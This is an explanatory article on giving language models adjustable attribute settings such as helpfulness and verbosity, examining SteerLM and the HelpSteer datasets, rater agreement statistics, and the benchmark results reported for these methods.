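# Helpfulness, verbosity and other product attributes as settings for language models

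## What does it mean to give a language model attribute settings?

Attribute settings are values that a user or developer passes to a language model with a request to specify how helpful, funny or long-winded the answer should be. An attribute here is any named property of a response that people or another model rate with a number. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, described a way to train a model to follow several such values at once in open-ended conversation. According to the paper, earlier research had controlled a single attribute of generated text in narrow tasks such as small talk.

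*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up from the same company, added a large set of human ratings. It shows a model's answers to the prompt "What is gravity?" at two settings of an attribute called complexity. At the low setting, the model answered that gravity is "the force that pulls everything towards each other", and mentioned the orbits of the planets and the tides. At the high setting, it described an attraction between any two objects with mass or energy, caused by the curvature of spacetime. A child starting physics would probably want the first answer and a physics student the second.

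On average, turning complexity up changed the model's answers less than the shift from tides to spacetime in that single pair suggests. The reading level rose from about grade 8.5 to grade 9.1 of the US school system. Verbosity, the amount of wording and detail, responded much more strongly, with mean answer length rising from 422 to 1,125 characters.

### Ordinary training and its single reward

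Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues that training on example prompts with example responses. For a prompt x and a response y made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, SFT minimises

−Σ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

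which amounts to making each token of the example more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

SFT treats every example as something to imitate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds a signal about better and worse. People look at two responses to the same prompt and pick one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these choices, so that the response people picked gets the higher score, and then train the language model to write responses that score well. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, give the quantity to maximise as the average over many prompts and responses of

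r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)]

where r is the reward model's score, π is the model in training and π_SFT is the model as it stood after SFT. The second term is a fine for drifting away from the SFT model, and β sets the size of the fine.

The r in that formula is usually one number, and one number has to stand for everybody. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, give a case with three users. Users 1 and 3 prefer response B to response C; user 2, who likes concise answers, prefers C. A reward model that learns from the pooled choices ranks B higher, and so user 2 gets B too. (They connect this with the Condorcet paradox, in which majority preferences run in a circle, but the case is simpler than that: a majority outvotes a minority.)

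Pooled choices can also hide what people were reacting to. Human and model judges sometimes prefer the longer of two answers even when the quality is similar, which researchers call verbosity bias. A reward model trained only on which answer won may end up rewarding length itself. Wang, Dong and colleagues call the reliance on such black-box preferences "intellectually unsatisfying" and inefficient. Dong and colleagues object that RLHF builds implicit values into the model that users cannot adjust. That is a little strong, since users can always type a request for a shorter answer. What a setting adds to a typed request depends on how the model learned to follow the setting.

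### Conditioning on attributes

Conditioning means training a model to produce a response given both the prompt and some extra information. Ordinary SFT teaches a model P(response | prompt). Attribute conditioning teaches it P(response | prompt, attributes), and the change to the formula is correspondingly small. Dong and colleagues minimise

−Σ log P(yᵢ | v, x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

where v is the list of attribute values. In practice v is a string of text such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9" that sits between the user's prompt and the response. The training loss counts only the tokens of the response, so the model learns to write an answer that fits the string and does not learn to write the string.

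Suppose the training data contain both of the gravity answers above. Plain SFT trains the model towards both, so it will later produce something like one or the other more or less by chance. If the first answer is labelled "complexity 1" and the second "complexity 4", the model can learn which kind of answer goes with which number, and a user can then ask for either.

The same trick makes bad answers useful. A muddled response with a low quality label is an example of what low quality looks like, and the developer simply never asks for low quality later. Dong and colleagues trained on all 48,800 conversations in Open Assistant, a crowdsourced dataset, without filtering out the poor ones. When they tested the model they set quality and helpfulness to 9, the top of their scale. (A separate model, which they had fitted to human ratings, supplied the labels for training.)

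An attribute setting is a number defined by a scale on which people have rated thousands of responses. In HelpSteer, for example, the top level of complexity stands for language that an expert in the field could have written, and the annotators had that description in front of them. The number is still only as good as the ratings. A written instruction such as "explain it simply" has no such definition, so the model has to interpret the words, and "simply" may mean one thing in a question about gravity and another in a question about tax.

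Commercial products now offer similar controls. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* introduces a verbosity parameter with the values low, medium and high, and advises developers to change the parameter rather than their prompts. In its demonstration, a request for a poem about a boy and his first dog used 560 tokens at low, 849 at medium and 1,288 at high. Each figure comes from a single run, so the steady increase is only weak evidence of the parameter's effect. OpenAI does not explain there how it trained the models to respond to the parameter, so the method may or may not be conditioning in the sense above.

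Settings are also more limited than written instructions in some respects. Another help page from OpenAI describes the verbosity control as influencing the level of detail without setting hard limits, so a developer who needs a minimum length has to write it in the prompt. A setting exists only for an attribute that the model's developer has provided for, whereas an instruction can mention anything.

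### Target levels and preference weights

A setting can be a target level or a preference weight. A target level is the rating that the response should receive, such as "helpfulness 10, verbosity 1". SteerLM uses target levels. A preference weight expresses how much an attribute matters relative to the others, without specifying a level. Wang, Lin and colleagues write these weights as a direction. For example, ⟨0.8, −0.6⟩ means that the model should maximize 0.8 × helpfulness − 0.6 × verbosity, so verbosity counts against the response.

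An invented example shows how the two forms differ. Suppose a model could give four answers to a request for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet*, with ratings from 0 to 10. The last three columns give each answer's weighted score for three users who weight helpfulness and verbosity differently.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Verbosity | ⟨1, 0⟩ | ⟨0.8, −0.6⟩ | ⟨0.6, −0.8⟩ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one sentence | 4 | 1 | 4.0 | 2.6 | **1.6** |
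| B: a tight paragraph | 7 | 4 | 7.0 | **3.2** | 1.0 |
| C: a full page | 9 | 7 | **9.0** | 3.0 | −0.2 |
| D: a rambling paragraph | 6 | 5 | 6.0 | 1.8 | −0.4 |

B is both more helpful and shorter than D, so nobody who wants a helpful, short answer should choose D. Among A, B and C, each gain in helpfulness makes the answer longer. These three form the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. In *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, He and Maghsudi (2025) give informativeness versus conciseness as an example of such a conflict, and argue that training towards a single reward makes a model's behavior rigid. In the table, a single reward with the weights ⟨0.8, −0.6⟩ would favor B for everyone, including users who would prefer A or C.

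No answer in the table meets the target "helpfulness 10, verbosity 1", and perhaps no answer could. Wang, Lin and colleagues use this same request to object to SteerLM, because a model given a combination that is unachievable for the prompt may respond in an uncontrolled way. Weights avoid the problem, since some answer always scores highest. That answer also lies on the Pareto front as long as every attribute has a nonzero weight, because any answer that was at least as good on everything and better on something would have a higher weighted score. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) points out that the guarantee weakens when a weight is zero. With weights ⟨1, 0⟩, a page-long answer with helpfulness 9 and verbosity 10 would tie with C in the table, because the extra words wouldn't lower its score.

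A user may set a target that no answer meets, but weights have a limitation too, since they can miss some answers on the front. Suppose a fifth answer has helpfulness 8 and verbosity 6. It belongs on the front because B is less helpful and C is longer. But under any weights that favor helpfulness and brevity, either B or C scores higher. A user who wanted that compromise could ask for it with a target level but not with weights.

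The two forms can also be combined. Yang and colleagues let the user state weights that add up to 1, convert these into target scores, and write the targets into the prompt. They plot fronts for harmlessness against helpfulness and for humor against helpfulness. Each point on a front shows the two average scores on test prompts for one choice of weights. These scores depend on the particular trained model and the reward models used to score it, so better training could push the front outwards.

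A model can be conditioned on weights as well as on ratings. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) writes the model as π(y | x, w), the earlier conditional probability with weights w in place of attribute values. The model must receive w when someone uses it. If a developer rates ten attributes and then adds up the ratings with fixed weights before training, the result is again a single number, and user 2 from the earlier example is no better off.

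### Quality attributes and style attributes

Attributes can share a scale from 0 to 4, but users agree more about the best level for some than for others. Almost everyone wants an answer to be correct and coherent, and Wang, Dong and colleagues consider both critical to users' trust across all tasks. Such properties can be called quality attributes. The best level of a style attribute depends on the person or the task. Wang, Dong and colleagues give the example that executives, managers and engineers may need different amounts of detail in answer to the same question. Humor can improve a story but harm a formal business letter.

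Labeling answers for quality during training lets the model learn from poor answers without copying them. Since users will always want the highest quality, the developer can then fix that setting at its maximum and leave the style settings to the user. ChatGPT's personal settings look much like these style settings. According to a September 2026 copy of OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, users can ask for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji, and ChatGPT keeps "the same capabilities" throughout. There is no setting for correctness. *ORBIT* (2026), which steers a model without retraining it, increases helpfulness and coherence and reduces verbosity, all of which are attributes from HelpSteer.

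The distinction between the two kinds is not always clear. Dong and colleagues kept toxicity adjustable, even though low toxicity seems like something every user wants, partly to allow for unpleasant game characters. They dropped hate speech and the disclosure of personal information from their list, reasoning that nobody would want to turn those up.

### Who decides what can be set

Researchers chose which attributes to use. Open Assistant came with 13 labels for each response, and Dong and colleagues kept seven: quality, toxicity, violence, helpfulness, creativity, humor and inappropriateness. Wang, Dong and colleagues chose helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and say that the set is not exhaustive. Dong and colleagues call their adjustable attributes a "value system", with humor level and toxicity tolerance as the examples, which is very different from how psychologists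 who study human values use the term.

Why did developers choose properties like these instead of borrowing from psychology's theories of human values? Neither list includes fairness, for example, or respect for the user's own judgement, so a user who cares about those has no setting to increase.

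## What do the attributes measure, and how reliably can people rate them?

A setting such as "verbosity 1" will be vague if the raters' definition of verbosity was vague, or if two raters would often have scored the same response differently.

### The Open Assistant labels

SteerLM's first labels came from Open Assistant, a project in which more than 13,500 volunteers wrote conversations and rated each other's messages. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) reports 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings. Volunteers scored messages on five-step scales for quality, creativity, humor, helpfulness, violence and rudeness. They also answered yes-or-no questions about issues such as spam, hate speech and personal information.

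The guidelines explained most of these scales in a line or two. For humor, volunteers looked for "sarcasm, a play on words or other humorous embellishments". Only the ends of a scale had names, such as "serious" and "humorous", so each volunteer had to decide what the steps in between meant. A few very active people contributed a large part of the data, so the ratings may partly reflect their habits.

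Quality, the broadest label, measured how well a message followed the project's guidelines, with factual accuracy and helpfulness "first and foremost". The guidelines also required politeness, warnings on risky topics, concise replies and readable formatting. A reply could get a low quality score for failing any of these requirements, and the score alone doesn't show which.

### The five HelpSteer attributes

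For HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues described every rating level from 0 to 4. The table summarizes the attribute definitions and the descriptions of levels 0 and 4.

| Attribute | What the rater judges | Rating of 0 | Rating of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | How useful the response is overall | Misses the essence of the request | Fully in the spirit of the request |
| Correctness | Whether the facts are right and everything requested is there | Everything is wrong, or the task is not attempted | Nothing false and no necessary detail missing |
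| Coherence | Whether the response is clear and consistent | Incomprehensible | Clear and consistent throughout |
| Complexity | How sophisticated the language is | A child could understand it | An expert could have written it |
| Verbosity | How long or wordy the response is for the request | As concise as it can be | Particularly lengthy, wordy or detailed |

The raters also had worked examples. In one, the prompt is a paragraph about blue light from screens, with a request to summarize it in two sentences. The first response just copies the paragraph's opening sentence. Its sample ratings are 4 for coherence, 1 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness. The copied sentence contains nothing false, but its correctness rating is low because correctness in HelpSteer includes completeness, and the response doesn't do the task.

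Two better summaries of the same paragraph are both rated 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but one is rated 3 for complexity and the other 2. According to the guidelines, an average adult from outside the field "could not have written" a response at level 3, yet the summary rated 3 is a plain paraphrase of a text for general readers. If the sample ratings are hard to reconcile with the level descriptions, raters probably found complexity hard to rate too.

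*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the successor dataset, kept the five attributes and most of the wording. One of its examples shows that verbosity depends on the request, so it differs from a character count. The prompt asks whether a paragraph about a pop song contains any religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" has a verbosity of 0. The answer "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" has a 2, which stands for average length, although the same eight words would surely be a 0 in reply to a request for an essay. Both answers have 4 for correctness, but the longer one has only 3 for helpfulness, so those two attributes can also differ, at least in principle.

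In two cases the raters' instructions differ a little from what the researchers say they wanted to measure. Wang and colleagues introduce complexity as intellectual depth, but the guidelines asked raters about vocabulary and sentence structure. An explanation of a deep idea in simple words would get a low score. The researchers introduce verbosity as the amount of detail, but raters were to give a 4 whether the length came from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail". A high verbosity label can thus belong to a thorough answer or a padded one. (Coherence partly makes up for this, since its definition counts repetition as a fault.)

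The five levels are in order, but the steps between them need not be equal. On correctness, a drop from 4 to 3 means that a small amount of information is missing, while a drop from 3 to 2 means that the response may mislead the reader. Averages and correlations treat the two steps as the same size, and so does a model trained to predict the rating as a number.

### How the researchers collected the ratings

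For HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues hired about 200 raters in the United States through Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Each rater took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. They then rated responses from a 43-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, which wrote four per prompt. After quality checks, 37,120 rated responses remained.

HelpSteer's raters scored each response separately instead of choosing between responses to the same prompt. This saves work because four responses need only four ratings but form six pairs to compare, and ten responses form 45 pairs. Setting a target level also requires ratings, because a comparison shows only which response is better, not where each one falls on the scale. However, a strict rater's 2 may be a lenient rater's 3. Only one person rated each response, so we can't tell from these ratings how often a second person would have agreed.

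HelpSteer2 had more people rate fewer responses. About 1,000 US raters worked on it, and the final dataset has 21,362 responses, two for each of 10,681 prompts. At least three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the first three helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. Responses had 3.41 raters on average, which implies that about one in five needed the extra two raters.

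These raters scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other. Wang and colleagues wanted them to calibrate their scores, so that a much better response would get a much higher rating. But this made the ratings less independent than in the earlier design, and there are signs that it changed them. *Poolwise* (2026), a study of how reward models score responses across different prompts, estimates that differences between prompts account for 24% of the variation in helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer, but only 2% in HelpSteer2. In HelpSteer2, the helpfulness ratings of the two responses to a prompt were even slightly negatively correlated (−0.08, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall in perfect step and 0 that they have no linear relationship). Raters may have pushed the two scores apart because they were comparing the responses. Another possible reason is that the two responses always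 came from different sources, whereas one model wrote all the responses in HelpSteer.

Complexity ratings, by contrast, depended mostly on the prompt. The ratings of the two responses to a HelpSteer2 prompt correlated at 0.65, and in both datasets about two thirds of the variation was between prompts. Almost any model will use technical language to answer a question about tax law. So the complexity labels reflect the topic more than how simply or technically a model could answer a given question, which is what a user who changes the setting cares about.

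### Agreement between raters

With several raters per response, Wang and colleagues could measure agreement in HelpSteer2. They used Cohen's kappa, which compares the disagreement between two raters with the disagreement that chance would produce. The version they chose is quadratically weighted:

κ = 1 − (average observed (a − b)²) / (average (a − b)² by chance)

Here a and b are two people's ratings of the same response. The chance figure comes from pairing the two raters' scores at random, without changing how often each rater used each number. Kappa is 1 when the ratings are identical and 0 when they match no better than random pairs. Because the differences are squared, a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1.

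| Attribute | Initial collection | After improvements | After dropping disputed samples | Rise in the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | +0.085 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | +0.078 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | +0.041 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | +0.011 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | +0.012 |

Agreement is nearly twice as high on helpfulness as on coherence or complexity, even though helpfulness sounds like the most subjective of the five attributes. This is partly because kappa corrects for chance agreement, so the same rate of matching scores gives a lower kappa when most responses get the same score. Suppose two raters use only the scores 3 and 4 and match on 90% of responses. If each gives a 4 half of the time, they would differ on 50% of responses by chance, and kappa is 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.80. If each gives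 a 4 to 90% of responses, they would differ on only 18% by chance, and kappa is 1 − 0.10/0.18 = 0.44.

Coherence in HelpSteer2 resembles the second case. Its mean is 3.64 out of 4, so most responses are near the top of the scale. Complexity ratings are also close together, with a standard deviation of 0.70, compared with 1.27 for helpfulness. Based on a rough calculation from the kappas and standard deviations, two raters typically differ by a little under one point on all five attributes. One point matters less for helpfulness, where responses range from useless to excellent, than for coherence, where it covers most of the difference between responses.

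That helps explain the low figures, but it doesn't make the labels any better for training. A coherence label of 3 instead of 4 may depend as much on the rater as on the response. Wang and colleagues describe the attributes in HelpSteer2 as predominantly objective, but the level of agreement between raters on coherence and complexity gives that description little support.

### What selection does to the figures

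Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791 for several reasons, only some of which involve people rating better. Wang and colleagues clarified how the guidelines apply to awkward cases, such as whether coherence should account for earlier turns in a conversation. That could have given raters a real shared understanding. But each response had up to five ratings, and the researchers kept only the three that were closest to each other. The quality checks also removed the work of raters who consistently disagreed with the rest.

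Suppose five people rate a response 0, 1, 3, 3 and 4 for helpfulness. Keeping the closest three ratings leaves 3, 3 and 4, which looks like near-agreement, but it discards the ratings of the two people who found the response unhelpful. They may have been careless, or they may have noticed an error that the others missed. Extra raters joined only where the first three disagreed strongly, so the selection affected the responses that divided raters most. The published figures don't show how much of the rise to 0.706 came from selection and how much from clearer guidelines.

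In the last step, the researchers dropped prompts for which the helpfulness ratings of either response still differed by more than two points, about 10% of the samples. Nobody re-rated anything at this stage, so agreement rose from 0.706 to 0.791 entirely because these prompts were removed. Over the whole project, the researchers left about half of all annotations out of the final dataset.

This is sensible for training a model, because noisy labels blur the difference between a 2 and a 3. But the final kappa describes how consistent the retained data are, and new raters shouldn't be expected to agree as closely on new responses. *Poolwise* reports a lower figure of 0.62 for the reliability of a single rater's helpfulness score, measured against the other raters, with 0.63 for correctness, 0.26 for coherence and 0.31 for complexity. It uses a different measure, so the gap from 0.791 can't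 all be attributed to selection.

The filter can also remove real differences in preference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that raters can disagree because of individual preferences as well as misunderstandings, and they chose the two-point threshold as a compromise. Responses that strongly divided raters are the most likely to be missing from the data, even though attribute settings are supposed to serve users who want different things.

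### Do raters separate correctness from helpfulness?

The final filter used only helpfulness ratings, but it raised agreement on correctness (by 0.078) almost as much as agreement on helpfulness (by 0.085). Agreement on complexity and verbosity rose by about 0.01. People evidently disagreed about helpfulness and correctness on the same responses, so the two may not be separate attributes.

The correlations point in the same direction:

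| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

For comparison, Wang and colleagues found that creativity in Open Assistant correlated with quality at 0.34 and humor at −0.10.

HelpSteer also reports a regression that predicts each response's helpfulness rating from its other four attributes. Together the four explain 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness, which the paper presents as a comprehensive account of what makes a response helpful. However, correctness alone explains 72.7% (the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness), so coherence, complexity and verbosity add only about 0.3 percentage points. All four contributions are statistically significant, but with 37,120 responses even a tiny contribution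 would be. In HelpSteer2, correctness alone explains about 89% of the variance in helpfulness.

Helpfulness and correctness scores can be highly correlated even if raters don't confuse the two, because wrong answers are usually unhelpful. The definitions also overlap, since a response has to do what the prompt asks to score well on either. Wang and colleagues suggest that when nearly all responses are coherent, as in HelpSteer2, factual accuracy has more influence on which ones are helpful. The wider spread of scores in HelpSteer2 would also tend to raise the correlation.

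Still, 0.94 is higher than these explanations comfortably allow. Rating errors normally weaken a correlation. If kappa is taken as a rough measure of one rater's reliability, the average of three raters has a reliability of

3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79) ≈ 0.92

and two attributes rated this reliably should correlate at no more than about 0.92, even if they were really the same property. With the reliabilities from *Poolwise* the limit falls to about 0.83. The limit assumes that a person's errors on one attribute are unrelated to their errors on the other. A correlation above it suggests that they are related, so that someone who was too generous about a response's helpfulness was usually too generous about its correctness as well. Psychologists call this a halo effect. The calculation is approximate and the excess over 0.92 is small, so it is a reason for suspicion and no more. Having one group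 of people rate helpfulness and another rate correctness would be a better test.

If there is a halo effect between helpfulness and correctness, it could run in either direction, but raters' explanations suggest that correctness is the more concrete judgment. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later dataset, raters justified their choice between two responses. On science and mathematics prompts, 62.4% of the justifications contained a word associated with correctness, and 17.7% contained one associated with helpfulness. The comparison somewhat favors correctness, because its word list is much longer and includes everyday words such as "missing" and "information".

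Users can hardly adjust helpfulness and correctness separately. The data contain few responses that are high on one and low on the other, so a model has little from which to learn the difference.

Verbosity's correlation with helpfulness, by contrast, fell from 0.26 to 0.06, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the HelpSteer2 raters were less influenced by length. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a follow-up in which people explained which response they preferred, offers some support, as only 5.9% of the explanations mentioned stylistic factors. But people had been instructed in the guidelines to focus on substance, and a person can be swayed by length without mentioning it.

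Longer responses may also explain the fall in correlation. The average response grew from 497 characters in HelpSteer to 1,493 in HelpSteer2. Extra detail often helps when most answers are short, but when most are already long, it may improve some and spoil others. If people liked a medium length and disliked both extremes, we would expect a correlation near zero. Whatever the reason, a weak correlation is useful for a setting because the data then include helpful responses at many different lengths.

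### GPT-4 as the rater

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 instead for *UltraFeedback*. They took 63,967 instructions, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and asked GPT-4 to score all 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 on four aspects: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Honesty, which has no counterpart in HelpSteer, here means knowing what one does and doesn't know and expressing uncertainty accordingly, so a false answer can still be honest if it admits doubt.

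The method addressed some of the same problems that arose in HelpSteer. GPT-4 received a description of each score and had to give a reason for every rating. It received all four answers to an instruction at once, in the hope of keeping its ratings consistent.

In their work on HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues were reluctant to trust ratings by language models without human validation. Cui and colleagues checked GPT-4's ratings by having three students compare 400 pairs of responses and mark each as a win, a tie or a loss. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, where random guessing would give 33%. The students agreed with each other on 54.7% to 58.1% of pairs, so GPT-4 agreed with a student about as often as another student did. It matched the students' majority verdict in 68.6% of cases.

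That result reflects how much people agree with each other as much as it reflects GPT-4's judgment. The students made only overall comparisons and didn't score the four aspects, so the check doesn't show whether GPT-4 distinguishes honesty from truthfulness any better than people distinguish helpfulness from correctness.

Having more automatic ratings doesn't necessarily make up for their faults. In an experiment from *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), a reward model built on a small language model performed better after training on HelpSteer2's roughly 20,000 human-rated samples than on 240,000 automatically rated samples from UltraFeedback. The two datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and attributes, so the improvement can't be attributed to human ratings alone.

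## How does SteerLM train a model to follow attribute values?

SteerLM trains a language model on labels predicted by a second model. People have rated only a small share of the available training data, and their standards differ, so Dong and colleagues first trained a model on the human ratings and used it to label the rest. They then fine-tuned a language model on the labeled responses and used it to generate new responses for a second round of training.

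The blue-light example from the HelpSteer guidelines, a request for a two-sentence summary, can illustrate SteerLM's four steps. Dong and colleagues used Open Assistant's attributes on a scale from 0 to 9, but the steps are the same for HelpSteer's five attributes.

### From human ratings to a trained model

Step 1 produces the attribute prediction model. Dong and colleagues turned each Open Assistant rating into a whole number and wrote the seven values as a line of text, such as

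quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:5,not_appropriate:0

The predictor is itself a language model. It reads a prompt x and a response y, and learns to write the line of values v by minimizing

−Σ log P(vᵢ | x, y, v₁ … vᵢ₋₁)

The attribute prediction model has the same role as the reward model in RLHF, except that it gives seven scores instead of one. In the blue-light example, its input is the paragraph, the request for a summary and the response that merely copies the opening sentence. It learns to output that response's ratings, "helpfulness:0,correctness:1,coherence:4,complexity:1,verbosity:1".

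In step 2, the predictor labels all the training data, including responses that people have already rated. It picks the most probable value at each point in the string. For example, it might give the copied sentence a 1 for helpfulness because raters usually gave similar responses a 1. That 1 would replace the original 0, which may have come from an unusually strict rater. The predictor can also label data that nobody has rated on these attributes. Dong and colleagues added 348,600 conversations from HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic that records which of two responses people preferred. These conversations made up nearly nine tenths of the training data.

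In step 3, the conditional fine-tuning, the string moves from after the response to before it, and a fresh copy of the base model learns to write the response given the prompt and the string. The copied sentence now follows a string that begins "helpfulness:1", while the two good summaries of the same paragraph follow strings that begin "helpfulness:4". In longer conversations, a string comes before each of the model's responses, so the values can change from one turn to the next. All of SteerLM's data for this step exist before training starts, whereas RLHF has to generate and score new responses throughout training.

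In step 4, the new model generates its own training data. Dong and colleagues collected every combination of attribute values that occurred in the data, kept those with a quality of 9, and drew from them at random. They added these values as text after the training prompts and sampled several responses to each. The predictor rated the responses, and the model was then trained on them with those ratings as labels. If the developers request a helpfulness of 4 and the predictor rates the model's summary 2, the summary is labeled 2 in the training data. This keeps the labels accurate, but the model gets no direct signal that it missed the requested value.

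### Why a poor response is worth keeping

Ordinary SFT on mixed data teaches a model to reproduce the mixture. The probability of a response is an average over all the label strings it might have had:

P(y | x) = Σᵥ P(y | x, v) P(v | x)

If 30% of the training answers to some kind of question are poor, a model that learns this distribution perfectly will also write poor answers 30% of the time. With the label in the input, the model can learn P(y | x, v) separately for each kind of answer, so the share of poor answers in the data matters less.

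*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a model that learns from both Wikipedia and Reddit. Without a label, the model has to infer the source from the preceding text, and a few Reddit-like sentences may be enough to make it continue in that style. A label identifies the source directly and makes the next words easier to predict, so training pushes the model to use it.

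Labels will probably work badly if raters were inconsistent, because similar responses then appear under different numbers and the numbers are less useful for predicting the response. Labels also add little if the prompt already determines them. Complexity ratings in HelpSteer2 depended mostly on the prompt, so a model could often predict responses nearly as well while ignoring the complexity value.

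The idea is older than SteerLM. Castillo and colleagues mention CTRL, a 2019 language model with codes for the source of a text, such as a particular Reddit forum, and 2023 work by Korbak and colleagues that marked pretraining text as good or bad. They also point out that models usually receive instructions and ordinary text through the same channel, which is a weakness because the text can override an instruction. SteerLM seems to share this weakness, since its attribute string is part of the prompt. Castillo and colleagues' own 3-billion-parameter model receives its control signals through a separate component that the text cannot alter. They report that it resisted adversarial prompts that overrode prompt-based steering in comparable models.

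### The original results

Dong and colleagues tested SteerLM on the Vicuna benchmark, a set of 80 prompts that range from factual questions to role-play and coding. They had GPT-4 score SteerLM's and ChatGPT 3.5's answers side by side from 1 to 10, presenting each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first answer. A 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model scored 655.75 points in total, or 104.2% of ChatGPT's 629.25. The result was notable in 2023, but the models compared are now long out of date.

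Twelve volunteers with a university education and some coding background also ranked answers from SteerLM, ChatGPT and Guanaco 65B, another fine-tuned model. The researchers converted the rankings into Elo ratings, a chess system in which the gap between two ratings implies an expected win rate. SteerLM's rating implied a 59% win rate against ChatGPT. However, the confidence intervals overlapped considerably (951 to 1,126 for SteerLM and 897 to 1,070 for ChatGPT), so the human rankings are weak evidence that SteerLM was better.

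Length is another reason for caution, because GPT-4 tends to favor longer answers with more varied vocabulary, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge. SteerLM's answers averaged 1,906 characters and ChatGPT's averaged 1,193. They conclude that the bias was slight, because SteerLM led the next-best model by 74 Elo points with GPT-4 as the judge and by 59 with human judges. But the next-best model was Guanaco with GPT-4 as the judge and ChatGPT with human judges. When human judges replaced GPT-4, SteerLM's lead over Guanaco fell from 74 to 63, while its lead over ChatGPT fell from 116 to 59. A length bias in GPT-4 would produce this pattern, because Guanaco's answers were nearly as long as SteerLM's and ChatGPT's were much shorter. People can have the same bias, so length may also explain part of SteerLM's lead with human judges. None of the seven attributes was length, so users had no setting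 to adjust it.

Dong and colleagues started from plain SFT on all of Open Assistant and added the method's components one at a time to see what each contributed.

| Version | Percentage of ChatGPT 3.5's score |
|---|---|
| Plain SFT, no labels | 79.7 |
| Human labels added | 96.2 |
| Training on the 3,400 samples with the top quality rating added | 98.1 |
| Predicted labels in place of human labels | 102.7 |
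| HH-RLHF and a small dataset about the model's identity added | 103.7 |
| Step 4 added | 104.2 |

Labels account for most of the improvement, and predicted labels did better than the human ratings the predictor had learned from. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the predictor averaging out noise and differences between raters, which is plausible given how much raters disagree. The last two gains are too small to be sure of. Scores for identical answers varied by only 0.2% when scoring was repeated, but that doesn't measure how much the result would change with another set of 80 prompts or another training run.

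The first gain of 16.5 points is over a rather weak alternative, because plain SFT on all of Open Assistant teaches a model to imitate the bad answers along with the good ones. A developer without labels for conditioning would more likely discard the bad answers first, and the table has no row for that. The closest is Guanaco, which its developers trained on only the top-rated Open Assistant response at each point in a conversation, and which reached 102.4%. But its base model was larger, with 65 billion parameters, and was pretrained on more text, so the comparison doesn't show how much SteerLM gained by keeping the poor answers. The experiment shows that using labels is much better than leaving poor answers unmarked, but not that it is much better than filtering them out.

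### SteerLM with HelpSteer

Later in 2023, Wang and colleagues applied SteerLM to Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and simplified the method. They converted all ratings to a 0–4 scale. They trained the predictor, a smaller model with 13 billion parameters, on both HelpSteer and Open Assistant to predict nine attributes: HelpSteer's five, plus quality, humor, toxicity and creativity. The predictor now output each score directly as a number instead of generating a string, which they found worked better. They dropped step 4 because it had added little.

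The conditional fine-tuning used only Open Assistant responses, so the human judgments in HelpSteer influenced the final model only through the labels. The SFT baseline used the same prompts and responses without labels, so comparing it with the SteerLM model tests the effect of the labels more cleanly than comparing models with different training data.

The researchers measured helpfulness with MT Bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10. The table includes direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

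| Llama 2 70B model | MT Bench | Mean characters | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | 7.54 | 1,193 | 1,536 |
| Plain SFT | 6.29 | 604 | 1,024 |
| RLHF on HH-RLHF | 7.21 | 832 | 7,168 |
| DPO on Open Assistant | 6.98 | 835 | 1,024 |
| Llama 2 Chat (Meta's own version) | 6.86 | 1,351 | not published |

SteerLM scored highest and used about a fifth of the computing time of RLHF. In a blind comparison by 12 volunteers, it won 62.9% of the time against the RLHF model and 57.5% against Llama 2 Chat. Length could again have helped, since SteerLM's answers were twice as long as those from plain SFT. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because Llama 2 Chat wrote even longer answers and scored lower.

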